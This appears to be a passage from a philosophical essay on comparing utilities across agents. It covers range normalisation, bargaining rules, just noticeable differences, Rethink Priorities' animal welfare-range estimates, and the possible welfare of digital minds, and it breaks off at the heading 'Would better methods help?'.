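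Armstrong concludes that range normalisation, which he calls the dumbest method, has the best formal properties. Agents' weights don't change if an option is listed twice, if an agent's preferences are reversed, or if someone adds detail that every agent considers irrelevant. But he is uneasy about including the worst outcome because he suspects it leaves the scale open to extortion. In the comments, a reader objects that extreme and remote possibilities shouldn't control everyday decisions, and suggests making an extra dollar worth the same to everyone instead. The reader also points out that this can give strange results for anyone who cares very little about dollars, since such an agent would get an enormous weight on everything else it cared about. A dollar is another possible common unit, and Caradonna and Raines have shown that there may be several.

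### The price of control

Bargaining rules set the zero point at the status quo instead of the worst outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets the status quo at 0 for both parties and each party's best possible result at 1, then picks the highest score that both can reach together. In the running example, the status quo is option B, and A would make the large agent worse off, so the rule chooses B however much the small agent would gain from A. To get A, the small agent would have to offer the large agent something in return.

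In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong uses the same two fixed points but adds the utilities. He thinks each party in a trade is really offering the other influence over its own decisions. His Mutual Worth rule therefore sets each party's utility to 0 in the status quo and to 1 if it had complete control over the other party's decisions, and chooses the outcome with the highest sum.

Suppose the galaxy could produce a trillion leaves, and that for both the republic and the slug each leaf is worth as much as the last. The republic would gain one leaf by controlling the slug, so a leaf is worth 1 to the republic. The slug would gain a trillion leaves by controlling the republic, so a leaf is worth a trillionth to the slug. Giving the slug's only leaf to the republic therefore raises the sum by almost 1. The slug loses everything it has, whereas under range normalisation it could claim a sizeable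 share of the galaxy. Armstrong accepts that a party can end up worse off under his rule, but notes that no party can lose more than it could have gained from full control.

We can work out *k* for the running example in the same way. Let *s* be the fraction of its range that the small agent would gain by controlling the large one, and *l* the fraction of its range that the large agent would gain by controlling the small one. Dividing each agent's utility by its own fraction gives

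*k* = *s*/*l*.

The small agent starts at its worst outcome, and control of the large agent could take it to its best, so *s* is 1. The small agent's interests count for less when it can do less for the large agent. If control of the small agent is worth 5% of the large agent's range, *k* is 20 and A wins. If it is worth only 0.1%, *k* is 1,000 and B wins.

Armstrong intended this, since he wanted the result to reflect relative power. But Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that the rule can also favour one of two parties with equal resources. Suppose Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice values every bit of it equally. Bob does too, up to one unit, but each bit beyond that is worth only a ninth as much to him, and he has no use for more than 1.9 units. Controlling the other party would raise Alice's utility from 1 to 2 and Bob's from 1 to 1.1, so the rule leaves Alice's utilities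 unchanged and multiplies Bob's by 10.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Resources before | 1 | 1 |
| Resources after | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Change in original utility | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Change in normalised utility | −0.9 | +1 |

Bob ends up with nearly everything because he cares so little about having more. If he cared as much as Alice, the two would have equal weights. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would leave each with one unit, since any transfer makes someone worse off.

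In Wei Dai's other example, two parties both value every bit of the resource equally, but one starts with slightly more. The richer party has slightly less to gain from control, so its weight is slightly higher and it gets everything. Another commenter added that the richer party should then refuse a gift that helps both but helps the poorer one more, because if it accepted, it would lose everything in the trade that followed.

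Armstrong defends the Mutual Worth rule by arguing that agents don't know whom they will meet. Suppose one party gets *x* and the other gets *y* under this rule, and an agent is equally likely to be in either position. It can expect (*x* + *y*)/2, which is at least the *h* each party would get under Kalai–Smorodinsky, because Mutual Worth picks the highest sum and *h* + *h* was possible. But agents often have some idea of how they compare with those they will meet. Wei Dai described an agent who expects to meet either someone slightly richer or someone with almost nothing, and so has an even chance of losing everything or gaining very little. A large agent that knows it is more capable than nearly everyone it will meet also isn't equally likely to be in either position.

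Even without these problems, the price of control wouldn't measure interests. If the small agent is sitting on a switch that the large agent wants to use, control of the small agent becomes more valuable, so *l* rises, *k* falls, and the small agent's interests count for more. When the large agent builds another switch, they count for less again. Neither change affects how good the small agent's life is or how much option A would benefit it. If the small agent made no decisions at all, which is nearly true of a newborn baby, control of it would be worth nothing, so *l* would be zero and no benefit to it could justify even the slightest loss to the large agent.

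The large agent might well refuse any terms that ignored its power, as Armstrong says, and two agents who have to live together may need terms that both will accept. A utilitarian can take that into account as a fact about which outcomes are achievable. But setting *k* by those terms would mean treating a harm as smaller because its victim couldn't resist it.

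## Can the smallest difference an agent notices serve as the unit?

The smallest change that an agent can reliably detect, which psychologists call its just noticeable difference, might also serve as a unit. Psychologists usually count a change as noticeable if a person picks out the larger of two stimuli at least 75% of the time. If one just noticeable difference matters equally for every agent, we can compare agents' gains and losses by counting these differences.

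In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) took this as a first principle: "Just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." He measured total happiness by adding up these increments across all individuals and moments. If one pleasure is *n* times as many increments above zero as another, giving it to one person is worth as much as giving the other to *n* people. By the same reasoning, taking the large agent from its worst outcome to its best is worth as much as doing the same for 100,000 small agents. Edgeworth offered this as a practical principle and didn't claim to have proved it.

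He used it to work out who should get resources. If each extra unit brings an individual less pleasure than the last, we should give each unit to whoever would get the most pleasure from it. The first units go to the individuals with the greatest capacity for pleasure, and others get a share only once those individuals' gains have shrunk enough. Equally capable individuals end up with equal shares, and more capable ones with larger shares.

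*Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (Baccini, 2025) describes the conclusions Edgeworth drew about unequal capacities for pleasure. He had already argued in 1877 that utilitarians never meant a gorilla to count for as much as a person. He thought a hundred philosophers would produce more happiness than a hundred capuchin monkeys, though the food that kept the monkeys healthy might not feed twenty philosophers. He believed that capacity for pleasure rose with evolution, and he used this to defend privileges of class and sex. But he hadn't counted how many noticeable steps of pleasure anyone had, and he admitted that some of his applications relied on supposed differences in capacity.

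### What grains of sugar reveal

Edgeworth's principle was about pleasure, which nobody could observe directly. Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) made limited perception part of the theory of preference, so that the smallest noticeable differences could be observed in ordinary choices.

In his best-known example, a person can't taste the difference between coffee without sugar and the same coffee with one grain in it, or between one grain and two. If indifference were transitive, anyone indifferent between A and B and between B and C would also be indifferent between A and C. We could then add one grain at a time and conclude that the person doesn't care whether the cup contains no sugar or several spoonfuls, but most coffee drinkers do care.

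Luce's alternative is a semiorder, in which an agent prefers *x* to *y* exactly when

*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) > δ,

where the threshold δ is a positive number. Suppose a drinker who likes sugar notices only differences of more than 50 grains. She is indifferent between 0 and 40 grains and between 40 and 80, but she prefers 80 to 0.

The threshold makes her utility function nearly unique. If an agent could detect every difference, any numbers in the right order would represent its ranking of outcomes. With a threshold, we can start from an unsweetened cup, find the sweetest cup that she doesn't prefer to it, and repeat from there, which gives cups with 50 grains, 100, 150 and so on. Every utility function with the same threshold must rise by exactly δ from each of these cups to the next, so we can choose only how it rises in between. If one outcome is more than four steps above a second, and the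 second is at most two steps above a third, the first gap is larger whichever function we use.

This method doesn't involve gambles. It also lets the large agent learn more from a perfect copy of the small one, because the differences the copy fails to notice would show how many steps it can distinguish. They still wouldn't show what a step is worth on the large agent's scale. Luce doesn't seem to have thought that his theory had settled how to compare people, since in 1983 he and Narens saw only "relatively modest progress" on that problem.

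### From steps to a sum

*Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) goes further and derives a sum from a single axiom. Each agent *i* has its own bundle of goods, a utility function *u*ᵢ and a threshold δᵢ. Society's preferences also form a semiorder, with utility function *u*₀ and threshold δ₀. The axiom, called Consistency, requires that when only one agent's bundle changes, society prefers one bundle to the other if and only if that agent does.

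Suppose we improve the small agent's bundle by exactly one of its steps. The agent doesn't prefer the new bundle, so society can't either, and *u*₀ rises by at most δ₀. If we improve the bundle by slightly more than one step, the agent does prefer it, so *u*₀ must rise by more than δ₀. Because utilities change continuously, a rise of exactly one step must raise *u*₀ by exactly δ₀. This holds for every agent, whatever the others have. So if one agent gains *a* steps and another loses *b*, society's utility changes by (*a* − *b*)δ₀. Dividing an agent's utility by its threshold gives its number of steps, and therefore

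*u*₀ = *c* + δ₀(*u*₁/δ₁ + *u*₂/δ₂ + … + *u*ₙ/δₙ),

where *c* is a constant. The formula holds between allocations that are a whole number of steps apart for every agent. Between those points, society's utility has to rise whenever an agent's does, but not in a straight line.

Each agent's weight is the inverse of its threshold, so an agent that notices smaller differences counts for more. If both agents' utilities run from 0 to 1, the small agent's threshold is 0.1 and the large agent's is 0.000001. Their weights are 10 and 1,000,000, and *k* is 100,000. Under option A, the small agent gains 10 steps and the large agent loses 10,000, so B is better by 9,990 steps, whereas range normalisation favoured A. A would be better here only if the large agent lost fewer than 10 steps, or less than 0.001% of its range.

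In Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem, the weights are inversely proportional to the thresholds, although the abstract of the version published in 2019 calls them "proportional". Proportional weights would make *k* equal to 0.00001, and A would win easily.

The theorem also assumes that every agent could always be noticeably better or worse off. Such agents have no best or worst outcome, so they have no range and no *k*, only a rate of exchange between steps. The two agents in the running example have best and worst outcomes, but the argument about single steps seems to carry over to them, as long as each range is several steps wide and utility changes continuously.

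### Why one step should count as much as another

Half of Consistency is easy to accept. If an agent prefers a change that affects nobody else, society should prefer it too. But this half alone lets us give any agent more weight than the formula does. For example, we could count each of the small agent's steps as 2,000 of the large agent's, which would make A better.

To exclude such weights, we need the other half, which requires society to disregard any change to one agent that the agent wouldn't notice. Argenziano and Gilboa defend this by treating such changes as too small to worry about, like the rounding on a tax return. Their defense is less convincing when the large agent can measure the small one's condition far more finely than the small one can. A hedonist who thinks pain can increase without the sufferer noticing would want society to count the increase.

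The argument doesn't apply to some agents. If the small agent registers light in blocks of ten units, it can't tell 41 from 49 but can tell 49 from 50. Its indifference is then transitive, because it is indifferent between two levels of light exactly when they are in the same block. Moving it up one block has to raise society's utility by more than δ₀, but no smaller change limits the rise. We could therefore again count each of its steps as 2,000 of the large agent's, this time without violating either half of the axiom.

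Yew-Kwang Ng had derived the same sum in 1975 from a different axiom. Ng held that *x* is better than *y* if at least half of all individuals prefer *x* to *y* and nobody prefers *y* to *x*. With two agents, a gain of just over one step for either therefore outweighs a loss of just under one step for the other. If social welfare changes continuously, a one-step gain for one agent must exactly offset a one-step loss for the other.

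Argenziano and Gilboa object that an axiom about counting individuals comes close to assuming that utilities should be added. They also dislike that, under the axiom, taking a cent from someone who won't notice and giving it to someone who will counts as an improvement. They consider this a kind of deception. Ng points out in a 2024 reply that the same transfer counts as an improvement under their own sum. The transfer does raise the total, though perhaps by too little for society to notice.

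Ng's more serious objection is that Consistency is compelling only if agents care about nothing but their own bundles and share no surroundings. If both agents are in the same room, giving the small agent more light also changes the large agent's situation. Ng would therefore hold the other agents' utilities fixed instead of their bundles. But then we can't measure everything by watching agents choose goods for themselves, as Argenziano and Gilboa had hoped to do.

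Argenziano and Gilboa call their result weighted utilitarianism and Ng calls the same result unweighted, but the two versions differ only in notation. Argenziano and Gilboa keep each agent's utility on its own scale and divide it by that agent's threshold. Ng first writes every agent's utility in steps, so that the small agent's runs from 0 to 10 and the large agent's from 0 to 1,000,000, and then adds them without weights. Option A totals −9,990 under both methods.

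Both derivations treat a step as equally important for every agent, and Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that Consistency implicitly contains this comparison. List (2002) argues that even the strongest evidence about people's choices doesn't settle how their utilities compare. To settle that, we have to assume a fixed connection between something observable and utility, or give certain states of affairs moral significance. Counting steps requires such an assumption, so we need a reason to think that an agent with finer perception has more at stake.

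### Better sensors and the same desires

The cases Argenziano and Gilboa use to support the assumption are all about humans. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from a parking space, while another driver may not. A starving person notices ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who spends $500 a day probably wouldn't notice another dollar's worth of goods. In each case, the person with the greater need also notices smaller differences, so counting steps gives the answer most people would accept.

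We can change what people notice without changing what they need. If every parking space had a sign showing its exact distance from the entrance, nearly all drivers would reliably choose the nearer of two spaces. The distance between the same two spaces would then contain many more noticeable differences, although the walk would be no harder.

Suppose the small agent's choices are unreliable because its light sensor is noisy. Averaging independent readings divides the noise by the square root of their number, so with four readings the agent could detect differences half as large and would have 20 steps instead of 10. If it took slightly more than a million readings before each choice, it would have more than 10,000 steps, *k* would fall below 100 and option A would win, even though the agent would want light exactly as much as before.

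Extra memory can do the same. If an agent stores the level of light as a binary number, each additional bit doubles the number of levels it can distinguish. With 13 bits, the small agent would have 8,192 levels, so *k* would be about 122 and B would win, but a fourteenth bit would halve *k* to about 61 and A would win.

In the choice model with the reliability parameter *λ*, an agent picks the better of two options 75% of the time when *λ* times the difference in reward is about 1.1. Its threshold is therefore about 1.1/*λ*. Counting steps makes its weight proportional to *λ*, so an agent gets more weight whether it cares more or just makes fewer mistakes.

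The 75% standard is also a convention, and it can affect *k*. In the same model, the threshold for choosing correctly 90% of the time is twice as large. The small agent might be noisy in this way while the large agent always detects differences above its threshold and never detects smaller ones. Raising the standard to 90% would then halve the small agent's number of steps and leave the large agent's unchanged, which would double *k* to 200,000. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that one could apply their axiom at every standard at once, but the relative weights of these two agents would change with the standard.

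A defender could follow Edgeworth and count steps of pleasure instead of steps of light or distance. A sign in a car park wouldn't add any, because it doesn't make the walk less tiring. But we could no longer count the steps just by watching choices, and finer discrimination would still give an agent more weight. Suppose two agents' pleasures span the same range of intensity, but one agent can distinguish ten steps within it and the other a million. Counting steps gives the second agent 100,000 times the weight, even though neither can feel anything that the other can't. Someone who could measure the intensities themselves, perhaps from physical evidence, wouldn't need to count steps.

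Argenziano and Gilboa consider a related objection. A wine connoisseur can tell apart many levels of quality between a fine wine and an ordinary one, while a layperson can tell apart hardly any, so maximizing the sum means giving the fine wine to the connoisseur. They agree that this seems unfair, and they think it does because the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine but has never had the chance, and because the connoisseur may have learned by being able to afford it.

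Their answer is to count steps over time. In their model, someone who drinks an amount *w* of fine wine in the first year gets *A* log(1 + *w*) steps from it. In the second year, the multiplier rises from *A* to *A* + *B*(1 − e^(−*w*)), where *w* is still the first-year amount and *B* measures the person's ability to learn. Suppose one litre is available each year, the connoisseur has *A* = 10 and *B* = 0, and the layperson has *A* = 0 and *B* = 40.

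| Who gets both litres | First year | Second year | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connoisseur | 6.9 | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| Layperson | 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

Educating the layperson is better here than giving everything to the connoisseur. If *B* were 10, however, the layperson would get only about 4.4 steps from the two litres, so the connoisseur should get both litres.

This answer depends on the layperson's ability to learn. If the small agent can never distinguish more than ten steps, its *B* is zero, and considering a longer period doesn't change that. If we can improve its perception, maximizing the sum may require us to do so just to create more steps. For agents with replaceable sensors, fitting finer ones might be the cheapest way to raise the total, even if the agents cared no more than before about what they sensed.

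### Comparisons read from society's choices

More recent proposals look for comparisons in other kinds of choice. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2025), starts from the choices of a society that already has to balance its members' interests. This society doesn't settle on a single set of weights. It has a set Λ of acceptable weights and judges each option by the ones that give the lowest total:

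*W*(*x*) = min over *λ* in Λ of Σ *λ*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*x*).

Here *λ*ᵢ is agent *i*'s weight, not its reliability. Suppose the small agent's weight can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest going to the large agent. When the small agent is worse off, the total is lowest if its weight is 0.7, so society would give up to 7/3 units of the large agent's utility to raise the small agent's by one unit. Society would give up only 3/7 of a unit when the small agent is better off, because the total is then lowest at a weight of 0.3.

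An observer can look for the point where this rate changes, because society treats the two agents as equally well off there. Suppose the rate changes at 40% of the way up the large agent's range when the small agent is at its worst, and at 42% when the small agent is at its best. The small agent's whole range then corresponds to 2% of the large agent's, so *k* is 50.

With a single fixed set of weights, the rate never changes, so the method yields no information. Mononen calls utilitarianism a "knife-edge" case for this reason. A committed utilitarian therefore can't use the method to find *k*. Another society's choices would show only how that society compares the agents, so the result would be different for a society that treated *k* as 1 than for one that treated it as 1,000.

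Mononen also requires each agent's preferences between gambles to be orderly enough for a utility function to represent, so indifference must be transitive. For each agent, as in Karni and Weymark's theorem, there must also be two gambles between which only that agent has a preference. Gonczarowski and Segev likewise use preferences between gambles to determine their weights.

A coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar doesn't meet the conditions set by Mononen or by Caradonna and Raines, because her indifference isn't transitive. Argenziano and Gilboa's method relies on this limitation, but it can't handle the seed-chooser, whose strict preferences form a cycle. An agent that only crawls toward the brighter side of a dish might show which light levels it can tell apart. But if it never responds to odds, it has no preferences between gambles for Mononen's method to use.

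## Does more computation mean stronger feelings?

An agent may have feelings even if its choices never depend on probabilities. If the intensity of a feeling is a real quantity, as temperature is, then *k* has a true value even when neither agent's choices reveal it, and we can try to estimate it from physical and behavioural signs. Hedonists find this view the most natural.

Suppose an elephant's welfare can run from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009, where 0 is neutral. An elephant at 10% of its worst possible welfare is at −0.09, and an ant at 50% of its worst is at −0.0045, so the elephant is worse off. If both scales ran from −1 to 1, the ant would be worse off.

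A range measured in welfare is called a welfare range. The elephant's is 1.8 and the ant's is 0.018, so *k* is 100 and option A ties with doing nothing.

These numbers are only an illustration. To get real ones, we need to know what makes one agent's range wider than another's and whether computational capacity is a factor.

### Nine ways to have more welfare

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) lists nine ways conscious machines might get more welfare than humans do from the same resources.

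| Route | What would increase |
|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | The number of minds |
| Cost of living | The number of years of life that the resources support |
| Subjective speed | The felt time in each calendar year |
| Hedonic skew | The share of time spent in pleasant states |
| Hedonic range | The intensity of the best and worst feelings |
| Inexpensive preferences | The ease of satisfying preferences |
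| Preference strength | The importance of each preference |
| Objective goods and flourishing | Knowledge, achievement, friendship and virtue |
| Mind scale | The amount of awareness in a single mind |

Several of these wouldn't affect *k*. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that having more minds doesn't make any one of them better at turning resources into welfare. A mind that enjoys a mild pleasure all day doesn't have a wider range than one that enjoys it for an hour. And a mind that only wants there to be at least fourteen stars (one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples) is already satisfied, but we can't infer from that how much its satisfaction is worth.

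They think stronger preferences are harder to create than ones that take little computation, because a utility function has no fixed unit. They also doubt that we should solve this by giving every agent equal weight, since a digital thermostat might then count as much as a complex mind.

The link between computation and welfare is clearest if well-being includes achievement. Shulman and Bostrom cite an account on which the best achievements come from challenging plans made up of many layers of smaller plans. A large agent could complete plans that a small one couldn't represent. But we would still have to decide whether a plan with a million parts is worth 100,000 times as much as one with ten, or only slightly more.

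For a hedonist, extra computation would matter only if it produced more feeling. It might make feelings last longer, produce more of them, or make them stronger.

### Running faster

Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. Suppose the large agent runs 1,000 times as fast as the small one, and their feelings have equally wide ranges at each moment. Suppose also that the effects of option A last for one hour by the clock. If felt time is what matters, the small agent gains its whole range for one hour and the large agent loses 1% of its range for 1,000 hours. The loss is ten times the gain, as it would be if *k* were 1,000.

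Speed matters here only because the effects last for a set amount of clock time. If each agent instead experienced one subjective hour of gain or loss, the large agent's hour would be over in 3.6 seconds, and its loss would be a hundredth of the small agent's gain.

We can test the idea that subjective time matters by imagining the same conscious program running on two computers, one twice as fast as the other. It goes through the same states in the same order on both, and remembers the same thoughts afterwards. If we measured its welfare by clock time, a headache would do twice as much harm on the slower computer, even though the program couldn't tell the difference. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think subjective time is the right measure. Someone who identifies a feeling with a physical process could still insist that a process lasting twice as long contains twice as much of the feeling.

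It is less clear that felt time runs faster in an animal with quicker senses. One possible sign is the critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. An animal that sees flicker where humans see a steady light might have more moments of experience in each second, or it might just have faster eyes. Jason Schukraft put the chance of morally relevant differences in the rate of experience at about 70%, and the chance that flicker fusion roughly tracks them, under ideal conditions, at about 40%. The measure would be even less reliable for machines, because a camera that takes 1,000 frames a second would score very high even if it experienced nothing.

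### Copies and spare parts

A large agent could also use its capacity to run copies of itself. Range normalisation gave us no way to decide whether to count copies separately, but a hedonist can ask whether two machines in exactly the same state have two experiences or one. Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that they have two. If they had only one, running a trillion identical copies of a suffering mind would do no more harm than running one. But changing each copy slightly, so that no two were alike, would then multiply the suffering by a trillion.

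Counting experiences is harder when the copies aren't clearly separate. Suppose an engineer duplicates every wire and switch in the large agent. If insulation separates the two sets, there are two computers doing the same thing, and on Bostrom's view there is twice as much pain. If the sets touch at every point, there seems to be one computer with thicker wires. It's hard to believe that insulation could double the pain. Bostrom thought that a machine could even have a fractional number of experiences if its parts were unreliable or if it was only partly parallel.

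The duplicated machine performs twice as many physical operations as the original but gets the same results. So we can't determine how much experience a machine has just by counting its operations. We would also need a theory of which operations belong to which experience.

### Estimates for animals

The most detailed estimates of welfare ranges are for animals. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published figures for 11 farmed species, expressed as fractions of the human range. It assumed hedonism, and it assumed that equal amounts of welfare matter equally regardless of who has them.

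There is no agreed measure of how intense a feeling is, so the researchers started from theories about what feelings are for. Pleasure and pain might motivate an animal by marking things as good or bad, let it compare different options on a common scale, or help it learn. On each theory, an animal that can represent more, make more complex decisions or have richer emotions might also have a wider range of feeling. The researchers searched the scientific literature for more than 100 signs of such abilities. They combined the results in several models, and adjusted for possible differences in how animals experience time and for the probability that each animal feels anything.

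*Weighing animal welfare* (Fischer 2024), a later book from the same project, gives revised figures for some species. This table shows the 2023 medians, the *k* each median implies if a human is the large agent and the animal is the small one, and the revised means.

| Animal | 2023 median (5th to 95th percentile) | *k* at the median | 2024 mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 (0.005 to 1.031) | 1.9 | 0.44 |
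| Chicken | 0.332 (0.002 to 0.869) | 3.0 | 0.40 |
| Octopus | 0.213 (0.004 to 1.471) | 4.7 | 0.27 |
| Carp | 0.089 (0 to 0.568) | 11 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 (0 to 1.149) | 32 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier fly | 0.013 (0 to 0.196) | 77 | 0.073 |
| Silkworm | 0.002 (0 to 0.073) | 500 | none |

Going by the 2023 medians, a utilitarian would choose option A for every animal in the table except the silkworm. But for each animal, either the 5th or the 95th percentile would reverse the choice. A pig's range is 1/200 of a human's at the 5th percentile, which makes B better, while a shrimp's range is wider than a human's at the 95th. Some of this spread comes from doubt about whether the animals feel anything. Assuming they do, Rethink Priorities was 65% confident that the vertebrates' ranges are within a factor of ten of the human range.

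The organisation illustrates how to use such numbers with an example in which a chicken's range is a tenth of a human's, with human welfare running from −50 to 50 and chicken welfare from −5 to 5. Moving a hen out of a conventional cage might raise her welfare from −2.5, half the worst possible for a chicken, to −1.25, a quarter of the worst. Over a year, her gain of 1.25 is a fortieth of the distance from neutral to the best human state, so forty hens would gain as much as one human who got an extra year of full health.

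The estimate for shrimp rose almost ninefold between 2023 and 2024, and the one for black soldier flies almost sixfold, possibly because the researchers had become more confident that these animals can feel. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer says the basic method is unchanged. He still concludes that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than human pain, but he expects the numbers to keep changing. The website for *Weighing Animal Welfare* presents the results as tentative and a proof of concept.

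Other theories of welfare might not change the results much. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare even if they aren't all of it, so the choice of theory would probably change the estimated differences by less than a factor of ten. That makes the result for pigs fairly secure, but the result for shrimp less so, because multiplying a *k* of 32 by five would make B better.

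A bigger concern is that the researchers recorded each trait as either present or absent. The simplest way to combine such scores is to count the traits. If humans have all 100 and an animal has 30, the animal's range comes out at 0.3 of the human one, whether its version of each trait is almost as developed as ours or barely present. For *k* to reach 100, the animal would have to have only one of the traits. A method like this is unlikely to find a very large *k* even if the true value is large, unless the animal may not be sentient. Rethink Priorities accepts that scoring by degree would be better, but says the evidence doesn't allow it for many traits.

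The researchers treated missing data as evidence for larger differences, which counts against the animals. They also admit that some results look implausible. For example, bees have a wider estimated range than salmon, but the researchers didn't know how to correct this without being arbitrary. They have no independent way to check whether any of the estimates is accurate.

### Counting neurons

A honeybee has about a million neurons and a human about 86 billion. If welfare ranges were proportional to neuron counts, *k* would be about 86,000. Rethink Priorities' median estimate of a bee's welfare range, 0.071 of a human's, implies a *k* of about 14.

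The philosopher Adam Shriver is among those who argue against using neuron counts to measure welfare, even though neurons are the closest thing animals have to a standard unit of computing hardware. Many neurons do work that seems to have little to do with how good or bad an animal feels. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people can be just as aware as people with excellent sight. Even extra neurons in the parts of the brain that handle pain might only help an animal locate an injury or distinguish more degrees of pain.

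Welfare could also rise with the number of neurons, but much more slowly. If we assume that the range is proportional to the number of neurons raised to some power *e*, an agent with *r* times as many neurons as another has

*k* = *r*^*e*.

The same formula can be applied to other kinds of components. For a large agent with 100,000 times as many as the small one, it gives:

| Exponent *e* | *k* | Better option |
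|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A |
| 0.188 | about 9 | A |
| 0.4 | 100 | Tie |
| 0.5 | about 316 | B |
| 1 | 100,000 | B |

Raising neuron counts to the power of 0.188 accounts for about 79% of the variation in the 2024 book's estimates. But the fit is to the estimates, not to feelings, so as evidence about feelings it is no stronger than the estimates are. Nothing about animals implies that the same exponent would hold for a machine's transistors.

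The exponent also determines whether large minds use their components efficiently. At 0.188, one large agent has about nine times the small agent's range, but the same components could make 100,000 small agents. If the exponent were above 1, one large mind would be a better use of the components than many small ones. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. That is a reason to doubt any scale on which they are, though we can't infer from it in which direction the scale is wrong.

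### Could every range be equal?

In *Capacity for Welfare across Species* (2022), the philosopher Tatjana Višak argues that greater cognitive capacity doesn't give an animal a greater capacity for welfare. If she is right, the ranges are equally wide and *k* is 1. This is a stronger claim than saying we should treat the ranges as equal out of fairness. Her view has consequences that many philosophers have wanted to avoid. If a human and a hen had equally strong interests in continuing to live and we could save only one, some moral theories imply that we should toss a coin.

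We could get equal ranges by measuring each animal's welfare against its own potential. A mouse with the best life a mouse can have would then be as well off as a human with the best life a human can have. Fischer's volume includes a chapter against views like this, which seem to give implausible results when an individual's potential changes. Suppose a drug permanently prevents someone from feeling anything worse than a mild itch. If we measure welfare against potential, the itch is now as bad for that person as torture would have been before.

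The same chapter replies to an evolutionary argument for equal ranges. The argument might be that feelings exist to guide behaviour, and an ant needs to avoid death as much as an elephant does, so both need a feeling that can override all others. But an ant's behaviour depends on how strong its feelings are relative to one another. If we doubled the strength of all of them, it might make the same choices, just as it would if we wrote its utilities in a different unit. Natural selection would then not favour making the ant's strongest feeling as intense as the elephant's, unless intensity itself affected fitness.

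Shulman and Bostrom use evolution to argue that digital minds could have much stronger pleasures than humans do. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal improves them nearly as much. Selection may therefore have given animals more intense pains than pleasures. Engineers would be free to make a machine's pleasures as intense as the worst pains. This is a reasonable argument that pleasure could be more intense than it is in humans, but it gives less support to their more speculative suggestion that machines could feel bliss or misery completely outside human experience.

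*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* doubts that the strongest possible pleasure differs between conscious minds. Its author thinks that one of the best solutions to the problem of comparing feelings implies that every conscious mind has the same maximum. This might follow from measuring pain by its effect on attention. A slight pain is easy to ignore, while the worst pain takes over the whole mind, and a small mind can be taken over as completely as a large one. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a larger mind might be "more conscious" and so have more of an experience even when its intensity is already at the maximum.

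Very simple agents are a problem for the attention measure. If an agent's only feeling is a cold alarm that is either on or off, the alarm takes up all of the agent's attention whenever it is on. By this measure, the agent would suffer as intensely as any being can every time it was slightly too cold. Some people would conclude that such a simple agent can't feel anything, and others that attention is a poor measure of intensity.

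A commenter on the post raises another difficulty. Suppose one agent's worst pain outweighs its best pleasure by 20 to 1, and another's by 40 to 1. The two agents can't be equal in both their best pleasure and their worst pain. If the pleasures are equal, the ranges are 21 and 41 times the intensity of that pleasure, so the second agent's is almost twice as wide. If the pains are equal, the second agent's range is about 2% narrower. The post's author agrees that this probably defeats the simple version of the proposal. The difficulty wouldn't make much difference to option A, though, since *k* would still be far below 100.

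### From animals to machines

*Welfare comparisons within and across species* explains why measurements alone can't settle such questions. If one animal has twice as much of a stress hormone in its blood as another, it may feel twice as bad, or its body may release twice as much hormone for the same feeling. Both explanations fit the data, so we choose between them by assuming that similar animals work in similar ways.

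This assumption is reasonable for two pigs. It is less reasonable for a pig and a shrimp, although they share distant ancestors and some basic biology. A silicon system might have no relevant history or structure in common with either. Even if animals that process more information have stronger feelings, the same amount of processing in a machine might produce weaker feelings, no feelings, or states too different to compare.

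Traits that count as evidence in animals can also be easy to build. For example, Rethink Priorities considered reversal learning, the ability to stop a response that used to bring a reward. A fish with this ability also has a nervous system, and we have other reasons to think the fish may feel. A few lines of code can do the same thing, and the program would score as well as the fish if the trait is marked only as present or absent. According to *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, researchers have already tried to build systems that show some of the proposed indicators of consciousness.

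The same essay gives a reason to think comparisons with machines might still be possible. Human experiences vary systematically with what the brain's parts do, and stay much the same through many changes in its cells and chemistry. This suggests that feelings depend on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. If so, a machine organised exactly like a particular person's brain would have the same range as that person, and *k* would be 1. The essay's author puts the chance that AI systems could matter morally for their own sake at about 70%, though partly for other reasons.

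We could start with an exact copy of a brain and make a series of small changes, each making its feelings stronger. This would help us compare the feelings of machines that developed in that way, but not those of a large agent whose design had nothing to do with brains.

People tend to fall back on the amount of computation as a measure of welfare. The essay cites an estimate that training the AI model Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, roughly as much computation as 10,000 years of human experience. Treating this as 10,000 years' worth of human welfare assumes that training involves feelings and that each operation produces as much welfare in a computer as in a brain. The essay also reports a survey that asked experts to suppose that a machine-learning system capable of experience arrives by 2040. Their predictions suggested that such systems' combined capacity for welfare would exceed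 humanity's within five to ten years. Such a forecast requires guessing both how many machines there will be and how one machine's capacity compares with one human's.

### Would better methods help?

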